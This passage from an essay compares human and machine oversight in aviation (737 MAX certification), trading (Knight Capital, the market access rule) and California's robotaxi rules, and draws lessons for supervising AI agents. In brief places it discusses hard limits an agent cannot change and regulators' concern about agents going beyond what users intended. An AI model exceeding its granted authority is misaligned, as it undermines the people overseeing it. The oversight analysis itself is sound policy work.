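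The crew on that flight needed a third pilot, who had no flying to do, to handle the failure. A safe design shouldn't depend on one being there, though people who blamed the accident crews could cite the flight as proof that pilots could cope. Inexperience doesn't explain the Lion Air crash, since the captain and first officer had more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207.

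Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, telling pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if MCAS misfired. The order again relied on pilots to compensate for the software. Flight-recorder data suggest that the Ethiopian crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column. They then apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

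Crews may not follow such orders, as an earlier case shows. After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, the FAA told 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever an altitude horn sounded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes a later airline flight, with an FAA inspector aboard, on which the horn sounded and the crew did not put on their masks.

### Boeing employees who checked for the FAA

The FAA lets qualified companies do part of its certification work. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. Boeing paid them, but they represented the FAA when they checked compliance. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, which left two technical staff for each Boeing model.

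The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing employees. It later delegated more of them, along with safety documents on MCAS it had at first kept. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work, and company procedures that made it hard for them to talk freely to the FAA's engineers. According to the House report, one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but didn't pass them to the FAA.

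In *How Does the FAA Certify Aircraft?*, the FAA insists that it has never let companies certify themselves, and describes delegation as a way to apply more expertise. It also says it stays directly involved with new features through the Flight Standardization Board. The board's involvement did little to protect the MAX, because the board did not know enough about MCAS to ask the right questions.

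The specialists made a better case for delegation, arguing that delegating a lot of work doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator supervises it properly. The FAA could hardly duplicate Boeing's engineering staff, but it could have insisted on seeing whatever was new or critical. Some other authorities publish criteria for what a manufacturer must show them, but the specialists could not establish how Boeing and the FAA decided what Boeing had to show.

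### What has changed

The MAX returned to service in November 2020. The FAA's review of the redesign (2021) lists the reliance on one sensor and MCAS's repeated commands as the first two safety issues. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too far. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating findings of compliance for critical design features. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and protects the employees who act for the FAA from interference. It addresses the failure more directly than a larger FAA staff would have, since additional engineers could also have accepted the four-second figure.

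The FAA took back one delegated task entirely. Its own inspectors began issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX in November 2019 and for every new Boeing 787 in February 2022. The agency tried to return this work to Boeing in August 2023. The View from the Wing post says the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no objective criteria for this attempt and, for the 787, only three inspections to support it. The plan stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024.

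The next attempt had better evidence. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced "comparable production quality findings" from both over eight months, and it returned the task to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20. Alternating weeks was sensible because both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But the announcement included no numbers, and Boeing's inspectors knew that their authority depended on the results.

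As Airways (2026) points out, this decision concerns finished aircraft and does not let Boeing approve the MAX's design. The FAA has kept more of the design review for itself. When it certified a smaller version, the MAX-7, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. Certification took almost a decade. By examining so much itself, the FAA may catch the next flaw like MCAS, but it couldn't keep up with a product that changed every month.

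### How much credit oversight deserves

Airline flying became extremely safe under this system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and one US airline passenger death in more than a decade. The US record ended in January 2025, when a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people.

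Better engines, navigation and collision warnings arrived during the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the safety gain came from supervising pilots and aircraft together. Incident reports and independent investigations very likely helped, because through them one crew's mistake led to changes for everyone. The flight recorders from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes also led to changes, because they showed which control movements came from the software and which from the pilots.

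The MAX crashes exposed a gap between aircraft certification and pilot training, which depended on each other. Those who approved the aircraft relied on pilots to stop a runaway stabiliser, while those who set the training relied on Boeing to tell them what pilots might have to stop. Each group could follow its own rules and still leave pilots unprepared. Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. An office that relies on caseworkers to catch an AI agent's mistakes has the same gap unless someone tests whether the caseworkers can catch them.

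### Conditions that AI agents lack

One of aviation's advantages in finding the fault was that aircraft designs change slowly. Boeing spent nearly five years getting the MAX certified, whereas a vendor can replace the model behind an AI agent in an afternoon.

Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, so the FAA can station inspectors in their factories. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, but thousands of deployers adapt them, and no regulator could station inspectors at all of them.

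Pilots also perform much the same tasks on every flight, which makes it possible to rehearse emergencies in a simulator and define a competent response. An AI agent that answers letters and writes software on the same day has no comparable set of standard tasks.

Finally, airliner crashes are widely noticed, yet it still took two to ground the MAX. Faulty benefit letters like those from Philadelphia attract far less notice. Agents do have the advantage that an operator can switch off or roll back every copy within minutes, whereas the MAX stayed grounded for 20 months.

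### Certifying systems that learn

Aviation authorities are working out how to approve software that engineers train on data instead of writing line by line. For conventional flight software, the developer has to trace the code to a written requirement. Nobody can do this for the millions of numbers in a neural network, so regulators need a different kind of evidence.

The FAA published a roadmap for AI in aviation in July 2024. It separates *learned* systems, whose training ends before they enter service, from *learning* systems, which keep changing while in use. A learned system can go through something like the existing approval process, with each new version approved separately. A learning system would need continuous checks that don't yet exist. The FAA also tells engineers not to treat AI as if it were a person, because the people who design and operate it have to remain responsible.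 On this point the FAA is stricter than Reid and colleagues, who considered treating an agent as an apprentice.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued more detailed guidance in 2024. Under it, a developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate. The developer must then show that the training data cover those conditions and test the trained model on data not used in training. For example, a camera system that recognises runways would need images of wet, snowy and badly lit runways, because a system that works well in sunshine may not work in those conditions. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed rules for AI, starting with systems that assist people or work in a team with them and leaving more autonomous ones for later.

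This cautious start still relies on a person to notice the machine's mistake in time, which is the part of the design that failed on the 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers supply validated recognition and reaction times for each failure, with all the alarms that would accompany it, and that test pilots wait that long before responding. The same test would suit a learned system, though its mistakes may be harder to simulate because engineers can't list them all in advance.

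Freezing a model would also provide less assurance in an office than in a cockpit, because an AI agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and memory as well as the model. Aviation-style approval would have to cover all of these, and the agent would need retesting whenever any of them changed.

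## Financial markets: registered traders and trading algorithms

Trading firms change their software too often for a regulator to certify every version the way the FAA certifies aircraft designs. Securities regulators have instead kept the rules they wrote for human traders and extended some of them to the people who build trading software. They also require brokers to apply automatic limits to each order before it reaches the market, whether a person or a program sent it.

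### Licences for the people behind the software

In the US, people who trade shares for a brokerage firm have to register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A trader has to pass a general exam on the securities industry and another on trading rules. Her firm must assign her a registered supervisor, write down how it supervises her, and review her trades and messages. FINRA can fine, suspend or bar her.

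Since January 2017, FINRA has also required anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy to register, along with anyone who supervises that work from day to day. Suppose a head trader describes a strategy to a lead developer, whose team then writes the program. The head trader and the lead developer must register, but the junior programmers need not. If a firm buys a program and uses it without significant changes, a registered person still has to monitor how it performs.

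Designers of trading algorithms take the same exam as traders, which covers market rules but not software engineering. This requirement makes sense for programs designed to break the rules, for example by misleading other traders with orders they will cancel. The designer can't easily plead ignorance, and FINRA can end her career in the industry. The requirement does much less to prevent bugs, because an engineer can know every trading rule and still forget to test her code.

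The UK instead requires firms to certify each year that the people who approve the release of a trading algorithm, or check that it stays compliant, are fit for the job. This rule probably suits AI agents better, since a firm that uses an agent has rarely designed the underlying model but always decides whether to release the agent.

### Limits on every order

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to stop two kinds of order before they reach an exchange: those that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit, and those that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders. If a customer with a $50 million limit has already used $49 million, the broker's system should reject an order for another $2 million, whether the customer typed it or a program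 generated it.

The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. But the broker chooses the limits, and the SEC doesn't approve them in advance.

European rules, which have applied since January 2018, are more specific. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must then introduce it cautiously, with preset limits on such things as the number of instruments it trades and the size of its orders. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Another control disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

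Regulators also need to work out who did what after a market disruption. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to produce the official report. The SEC then ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks each order from when a broker receives it until it is cancelled or executed. Brokers report orders from people and programs to the same database, usually by the next morning.

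European transaction reports are better for attribution. They have one field for the decision to trade and another for its execution, and in each the firm enters either a person's identifier or an algorithm's code. The Philadelphia claims office could use the same format for its decisions, though it would still need a separate record of the reasons.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a software error cost the firm more than $460 million in one morning. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

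The error began with old code in Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router. It did not test whether Power Peg still worked, and no written procedure required it to.

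In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one, which still contained Power Peg. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Knight needed a procedure for sending such messages to someone whose job was to respond.

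Once the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending small orders to exchanges for customers whose orders were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the completions, but that information did not reach the router. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. As a result, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

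The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held a net position of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of others short, meaning it did not own the shares it sold. If these positions grew at an even pace, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second, so a limit that blocked further orders would have stopped the router within about a second.

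Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made Power Peg start on those servers too. The trading lasted about 45 minutes.

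### Why Knight's own reviews missed the problem

The market access rule had been in force for a year by then, and Knight had reviewed its controls. In that review, Knight mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to identify them.

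Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate. He did not notice that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him. They all believed that Knight complied, so they would probably have signed even if the wording had been correct.

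The SEC (2013) brought its first enforcement action under the market access rule against Knight, which agreed to pay $12 million. NYU Law's record of the case also lists a censure, a cease-and-desist order and an independent consultant to review compliance. The SEC's order charged only the firm, not any individual.

The penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight lost in the market, so the loss itself was a much stronger financial reason to prevent the error than the fine. But the threat of a loss changes behaviour only when people know they are taking a risk, and Knight's managers thought their controls were adequate.

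The SEC rightly concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode, but a second technician could also have missed the server. A limit linked to the router would have been a better safeguard because it would have worked regardless of what caused the bad orders.

### Warnings that a trader can dismiss

The limit has to block the order, because people often dismiss warnings. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but entered the figure in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The firm's hard limits blocked $255 billion of it. The rest triggered a pop-up with a long list of warnings, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling through them all.

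The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell the shares gradually during the day. It sold $1.4 billion of them on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined the firm about £62 million in 2024.

At Citigroup a person made the mistake and an algorithm carried it out, whereas at Knight a technician's mistake set off a faulty program. An investigator needs to distinguish these causes, but the same kind of limit would have contained both errors. Both firms had partial limits that failed to prevent most of the damage, so a regulator needs to know what a firm's limits are and whether they stop orders, not just that the firm has them.

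### The Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime began for banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by December 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities.

When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise her if she did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent or stop the breach. She only has to do what someone in her position could reasonably be expected to do, so she isn't liable for every software bug. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps but dropped the plan before it took effect, so the burden of proof is on the regulator.

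Managers can be liable for software failures under these rules, even when a supplier runs the software. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them adequately. The bank paid £48.65 million.

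Such penalties are rare. In the best-known earlier case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then head of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistle-blower. That case concerned his own conduct, so it offers little guidance to a manager whose software goes wrong.

In a 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator a favourable answer. All UK banks also joined the regime on the same day, so there was no similar group outside it for comparison. The small number of fines is ambiguous too, since it could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators seldom pursue them.

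The regime has probably changed what managers write down. A manager who may have to defend her decisions years later will keep records of meetings, reports and approvals. Those records help an investigator, but Knight had a certificate and eight supporting signatures and still lacked the control it needed. A record of a test in which the system rejected a deliberately oversized order would be much better evidence that a manager took reasonable steps.

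### How regulators apply these rules to AI agents

US and UK regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI agents and have not written new ones. FINRA's annual oversight report first discussed the risks of agents in its 2026 edition, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Deschamps Marquis notes in *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices* that the risks include agents going beyond what the user intended and disclosing sensitive information. FINRA encourages firms to develop supervision specifically for agents.

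The report also warns firms that use generative AI against a "set-it-and-forget-it" attitude. DLA Piper (2025) understands FINRA to expect some human oversight, modified quality checks, or both, to show that a firm's supervision is reasonably designed. That wording leaves much of the design to the firm. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reports that in January FINRA was still asking firms how they governed their AI agents, so FINRA may not yet know enough to be more precise.

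In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published the Mills Review in July 2026. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) expects AI systems to start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) lists the review's five levels of autonomy:

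- Operator: the AI helps when someone asks.
- Collaborator: a person and the AI plan and act together.
- Consultant: the AI leads and a person guides it.
- Approver: the AI prepares the work and a person signs off the main steps.
- Observer: the AI carries out approved actions while a person monitors it.

The Mills Review concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound", according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail* (2026) reports that people generally consider the Senior Managers Regime robust where AI supports human decisions. It is less clear how the regime should apply to more autonomous systems, and the review recommended that the FCA clarify this, according to CMS's *The Mills Review*.

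At the Approver level, a senior manager could show that her staff had enough time to check each step and that they caught planted errors. At the Observer level, the agent may finish before anyone looks, so her reasonable steps have to be mainly limits, tests and alarms that she set up beforehand. Trading firms have worked this way for years, but most firms probably don't yet use AI agents at this level. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80 percent of 105 firms had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

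The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. The publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Good practice includes clear triggers for referring a problem to someone more senior, and senior managers who question how their firm uses AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Knight's technicians similarly had to decide for themselves whether to disconnect the router.

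BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) objected that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. The complaint is fair, since a manager told to take reasonable steps to understand AI risks still doesn't know how much testing is enough. But a fixed checklist could make matters worse, because Knight's staff worked through their own procedures and missed the router. Detailed decisions in cases like Abarca's would help more, but they take years.

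The FCA was somewhat more specific on 24 November, saying that firms must show they understand how autonomous their systems are and can control the risks "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a third party supplies the agent.

Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* explains that a firm must work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether to accept payments the agent orders. A bank can check that a payment is within the customer's spending limit without knowing who sent the instruction, but this check doesn't show whether the customer wanted the payment.

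According to Legal 500, the FCA also plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to cover significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses are useful because they reveal weak controls before a disaster happens. Knight's $7.5 million loss in 2011 might have led another firm to test its own systems, even though Knight drew only a narrow lesson from it.

### What a numerical limit can check

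A computer can compare an order with a limit and reject the order in a tiny fraction of a second because orders consist largely of numbers, such as size and price. The check doesn't require the reason for the order, which makes the limit a form of buffering in Ashby's sense. Rejecting a sound order usually costs little, although a firm that needed the trade to reduce its risk could lose money.

Some of this carries over directly to AI agents in other work. Suppose an office lets an agent pay invoices of up to $5,000 each and $50,000 a day in total. If the payment system enforces both limits and the agent can't change them, the agent can't lose more than $50,000 in a day, even if a criminal takes control of it. The office can similarly limit how many files the agent opens or letters it sends.

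But a fake invoice for $4,000 would pass both checks. The problem is worse in a benefits office, where an improper grant may pay the same monthly amount as a proper one. A limit on the size of payments would therefore have missed many errors like those in Philadelphia. It also wouldn't catch the agent wrongly refusing a widow's claim, because a refusal involves no payment.

The office could instead stop the agent when it refuses unusually many claims. This would catch a fault that doubled refusals overnight. But if the 400 wrongful refusals in the earlier example were spread over 200 working days, they would add only two a day, and the office would probably not notice them in the total. To find them, someone has to compare the decisions with the marriage certificates.

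Financial regulators have the same difficulty with work that can't be judged by an order's price and size. A trader who places misleading orders can stay within every limit, so investigators look for patterns in the audit trail afterwards. An AI agent that recommends an unsuitable pension to a retiree could also stay within every limit. Her adviser's firm would find the mistake only if it reviewed the advice or she complained, possibly years later.

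## Roads: licensed drivers and driverless fleets

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses human drivers and issues permits to companies whose cars drive themselves. People and software carry passengers on the same streets under the same traffic code, so the DMV is probably the closest current example of one institution overseeing both as they do the same task. Most of the driverless cars belong to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, reports that Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state by September 2025.

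### Nobody to cite

That same month, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped the car and spoke to a company representative through its speakers, but didn't write a ticket. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* quotes the department's explanation that "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

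The officers had seen the violation and knew which company ran the car, but they had no legal way to act on it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman explains that a citation for a moving violation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence. This problem never arose with parking tickets, because the registered owner pays no matter who parked the car.

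The legislature had already passed a remedy in 2024, but it could not take effect until the DMV wrote regulations. The DMV finished them in April 2026, and police have been able to cite driverless cars since 1 July.

### From the traffic stop to the hearing

When a driver makes an illegal U-turn, a police officer writes her a ticket and sends a copy to the court. She can pay the fine or contest the ticket in traffic court. If she pays or loses, the court tells the DMV, which adds a point to her record. The DMV normally suspends her licence if she gets four points in a year, although she can ask for a hearing first.

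For a driverless car, the officer writes a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. It states the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's licence plate. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene. The manufacturer has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous and asked for a priority review.

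So the company itself sends the notice to its regulator, the DMV. According to the Assembly's paper, police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and it is unclear how they could check whether a notice arrived. A company that withheld notices would risk its permit only if the DMV heard about them from someone else. Police could close this gap by sending the DMV a copy.

A notice also carries no fixed penalty. Under the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute it. Groveman says the DMV will review each incident, decide what the company has to fix, and may restrict or suspend its permit if violations continue. Matthew Raifman, a traffic researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compares this in Popular Science to the way regulators handle pollution from a power plant. The comparison is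 helpful but imperfect, because a pollution permit sets a limit on emissions and nobody has told Waymo how many illegal U-turns are too many. Human drivers can look up how many points would make them lose their licence.

The DMV can get much better evidence about a driverless car than a court usually has about a driver. It can ask for video and for records of speed, braking and steering, whereas a driver's case may come down to her word against the officer's. Driverless cars must also save sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision, and the company must keep it for three years.

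The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lets a company contest a restriction before the DMV's director or a hearing officer from the department's own staff. Normally the department gives 30 days' written notice, and a company that requests a hearing within ten days gets it before the order takes effect. If the department finds an "imminent hazard", the order applies at once. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and its cars stay off the road or under restriction in the meantime.

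Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it seldom did. In August 2023, robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

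Under the new rules, the DMV can cut a fleet's size, limit its hours, bar it from certain kinds of road or from driving in certain weather, or require a person in the car. In Ashby's terms, the regulator now has more distinct responses, so it no longer has to choose between requesting changes and closing the business.

### When firefighters call

A firefighter can wave a human driver out of the way but has to reach someone at the company to get a robotaxi moved, so the company must now answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on the road. The cars also need a two-way voice link. The employee who answers has to know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let the firefighter move it, or move it as the firefighter directs.

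Emergency officials can also tell companies to keep their fleets out of an area. Under the regulation, a company then has two minutes to send its fleet an instruction to leave or avoid the area. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes this as a duty to clear the area within two minutes, but the deadline applies only to sending the instruction. A car stuck behind a fire engine could stay much longer without breaking this rule.

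### Remote staff and the San Francisco blackout

Robotaxi companies employ two kinds of remote worker. When a car can't handle a situation, a remote assistant gives it information or a new goal, such as a different route, while the car keeps driving itself. A remote driver controls the car from a distance.

In 2023, Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars received help 2 to 4 percent of the time. At those rates, 20 cars would keep one assistant busy for 40 to 80 percent of a shift. The upper end is above the 70 percent at which operators' performance fell in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. These figures are averages, so like any estimate of fan-out, they don't show what happens when many cars need help at once.

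On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Eventually the mayor personally contacted Waymo's chief executive.

If each of those stops needed only one minute of an assistant's time, they would add up to almost 27 hours of work, and 20 assistants working without a break would need about 80 minutes to finish. A human driver who reaches a dark traffic light may be slow and nervous but doesn't have to call anyone. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark signals better, which should reduce both the calls and the delays.

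The DMV requires remote staff to have training and a valid driving licence, but accepts foreign licences, so they can work outside the United States. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, and taxi drivers must take a six-hour break once they have driven for 12 hours in a day. Remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit, although they can get just as tired.

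When State Senator Dave Cortese introduced Senate Bill 1246, it included a limit on how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the signed law penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The law takes effect in July 2028. It is unclear whether it kept the limit on vehicles per operator.

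A fixed ratio would be easy to inspect but would go out of date whenever the software improved or the company moved into a harder city. A time limit is better because it measures the result, and the company can meet it with more staff or with cars that need less help. But 30 minutes is a very long time at a fire, and the stricter 30-second rule for phone calls only helps if someone calls. Regulators should test both limits under conditions like a blackout, since almost any staffing level looks adequate when few cars need help.

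### The first months

Nobody appears to have published how many notices of noncompliance police issued in the first five months or what the DMV did about them, so it's hard to judge whether the notices work. The available numbers on parking tickets suggest that small fines alone don't change much.

Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fleet was growing quickly, so the rise doesn't mean each car parked worse. The fines since January 2025 came to about $957,000, or roughly $115 a ticket, which a large company can treat as an ordinary business expense.

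Maxwell adds that 577 of the tickets came from one stretch of road near Pier 39. If 577 people had parked there illegally, the city would have had to deter each of them. Waymo could probably have prevented most of these tickets by programming its cars not to stop there.

### The freeway order

Waymo began offering rides on California freeways in November 2025. By the following May, its cars had driven into several construction zones. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up past the warning signs and lights and that police chased it. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Recalling a robotaxi mostly means changing its software. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the cars returned to freeways in July.

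On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, for both testing and paid rides. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, even after the fixes that followed the incidents in May. The cars can still use surface streets, but Waymo must show that they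 can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways.

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it wanted to evaluate its performance and that nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents.

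The department removed the hazard from every freeway in California within six days of the first November incident. One order was enough because a single company controls the whole fleet. The state doubles fines in construction zones for human drivers who ignore traffic cones, but it has to catch and convince them one at a time.

For the same reason, one fault can appear throughout the fleet. If one car misreads a line of cones, the cars behind it are likely to misread it too, because they run the same software. Three cars entering one closure looks very much like a correlated failure. Waymo reportedly plans to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If it did so without fixing such a fault, and the cars drove in similar conditions, the mistake would happen about five times as often.

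In the June recall, Waymo could correct every car in its fleet, but the correction didn't solve the problem. The November order keeps the cars away from freeway workers while Waymo tries again, and the DMV must then judge whether the new fix is better. The regulations let Waymo make its case by submitting data. The department would learn more by staging closures that Waymo had not seen in advance, with different arrangements of cones, signs and patrol cars. A supervisor can test a caseworker in a similar way, by planting errors among the files.

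Unlike a ticket, the order also causes a financial loss that grows with the size of the fleet, because some rides take longer and cost more without freeways. The contractor in the earlier example could save money by paying penalties instead of adding a safeguard, but a company that loses part of its permit can't make that calculation so easily.

The DMV still learns about many problems from outsiders. The I-280 incident became widely known because someone filmed it. The Assembly's paper says the department used to hear about stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news. Companies must now report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must also state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. Information about simultaneous stops is especially useful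 because it can reveal a shared fault before anyone has diagnosed it.

### Whether driverless cars crash less

Waymo claims that its driverless cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. A year earlier it claimed 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). These are the company's own figures, and they depend heavily on whether it compares its cars with people driving on similar streets.

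The claimed differences are large enough that a fairly big error in the estimated human crash rate would not erase them. If human drivers' real rate of injury crashes were only half what Waymo assumes, its cars' rate would still be 64 percent lower. But most of this driving took place on surface streets, so the averages are of little use for judging safety on freeways.

Raw crash counts can give the opposite impression. *California to Waymo* (2026), in the truckers' trade magazine Land Line, reports 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California from the start of 2026 to 19 November, 536 of them involving Waymo. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused and isn't adjusted for how far the cars drove. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added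 cars, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling.

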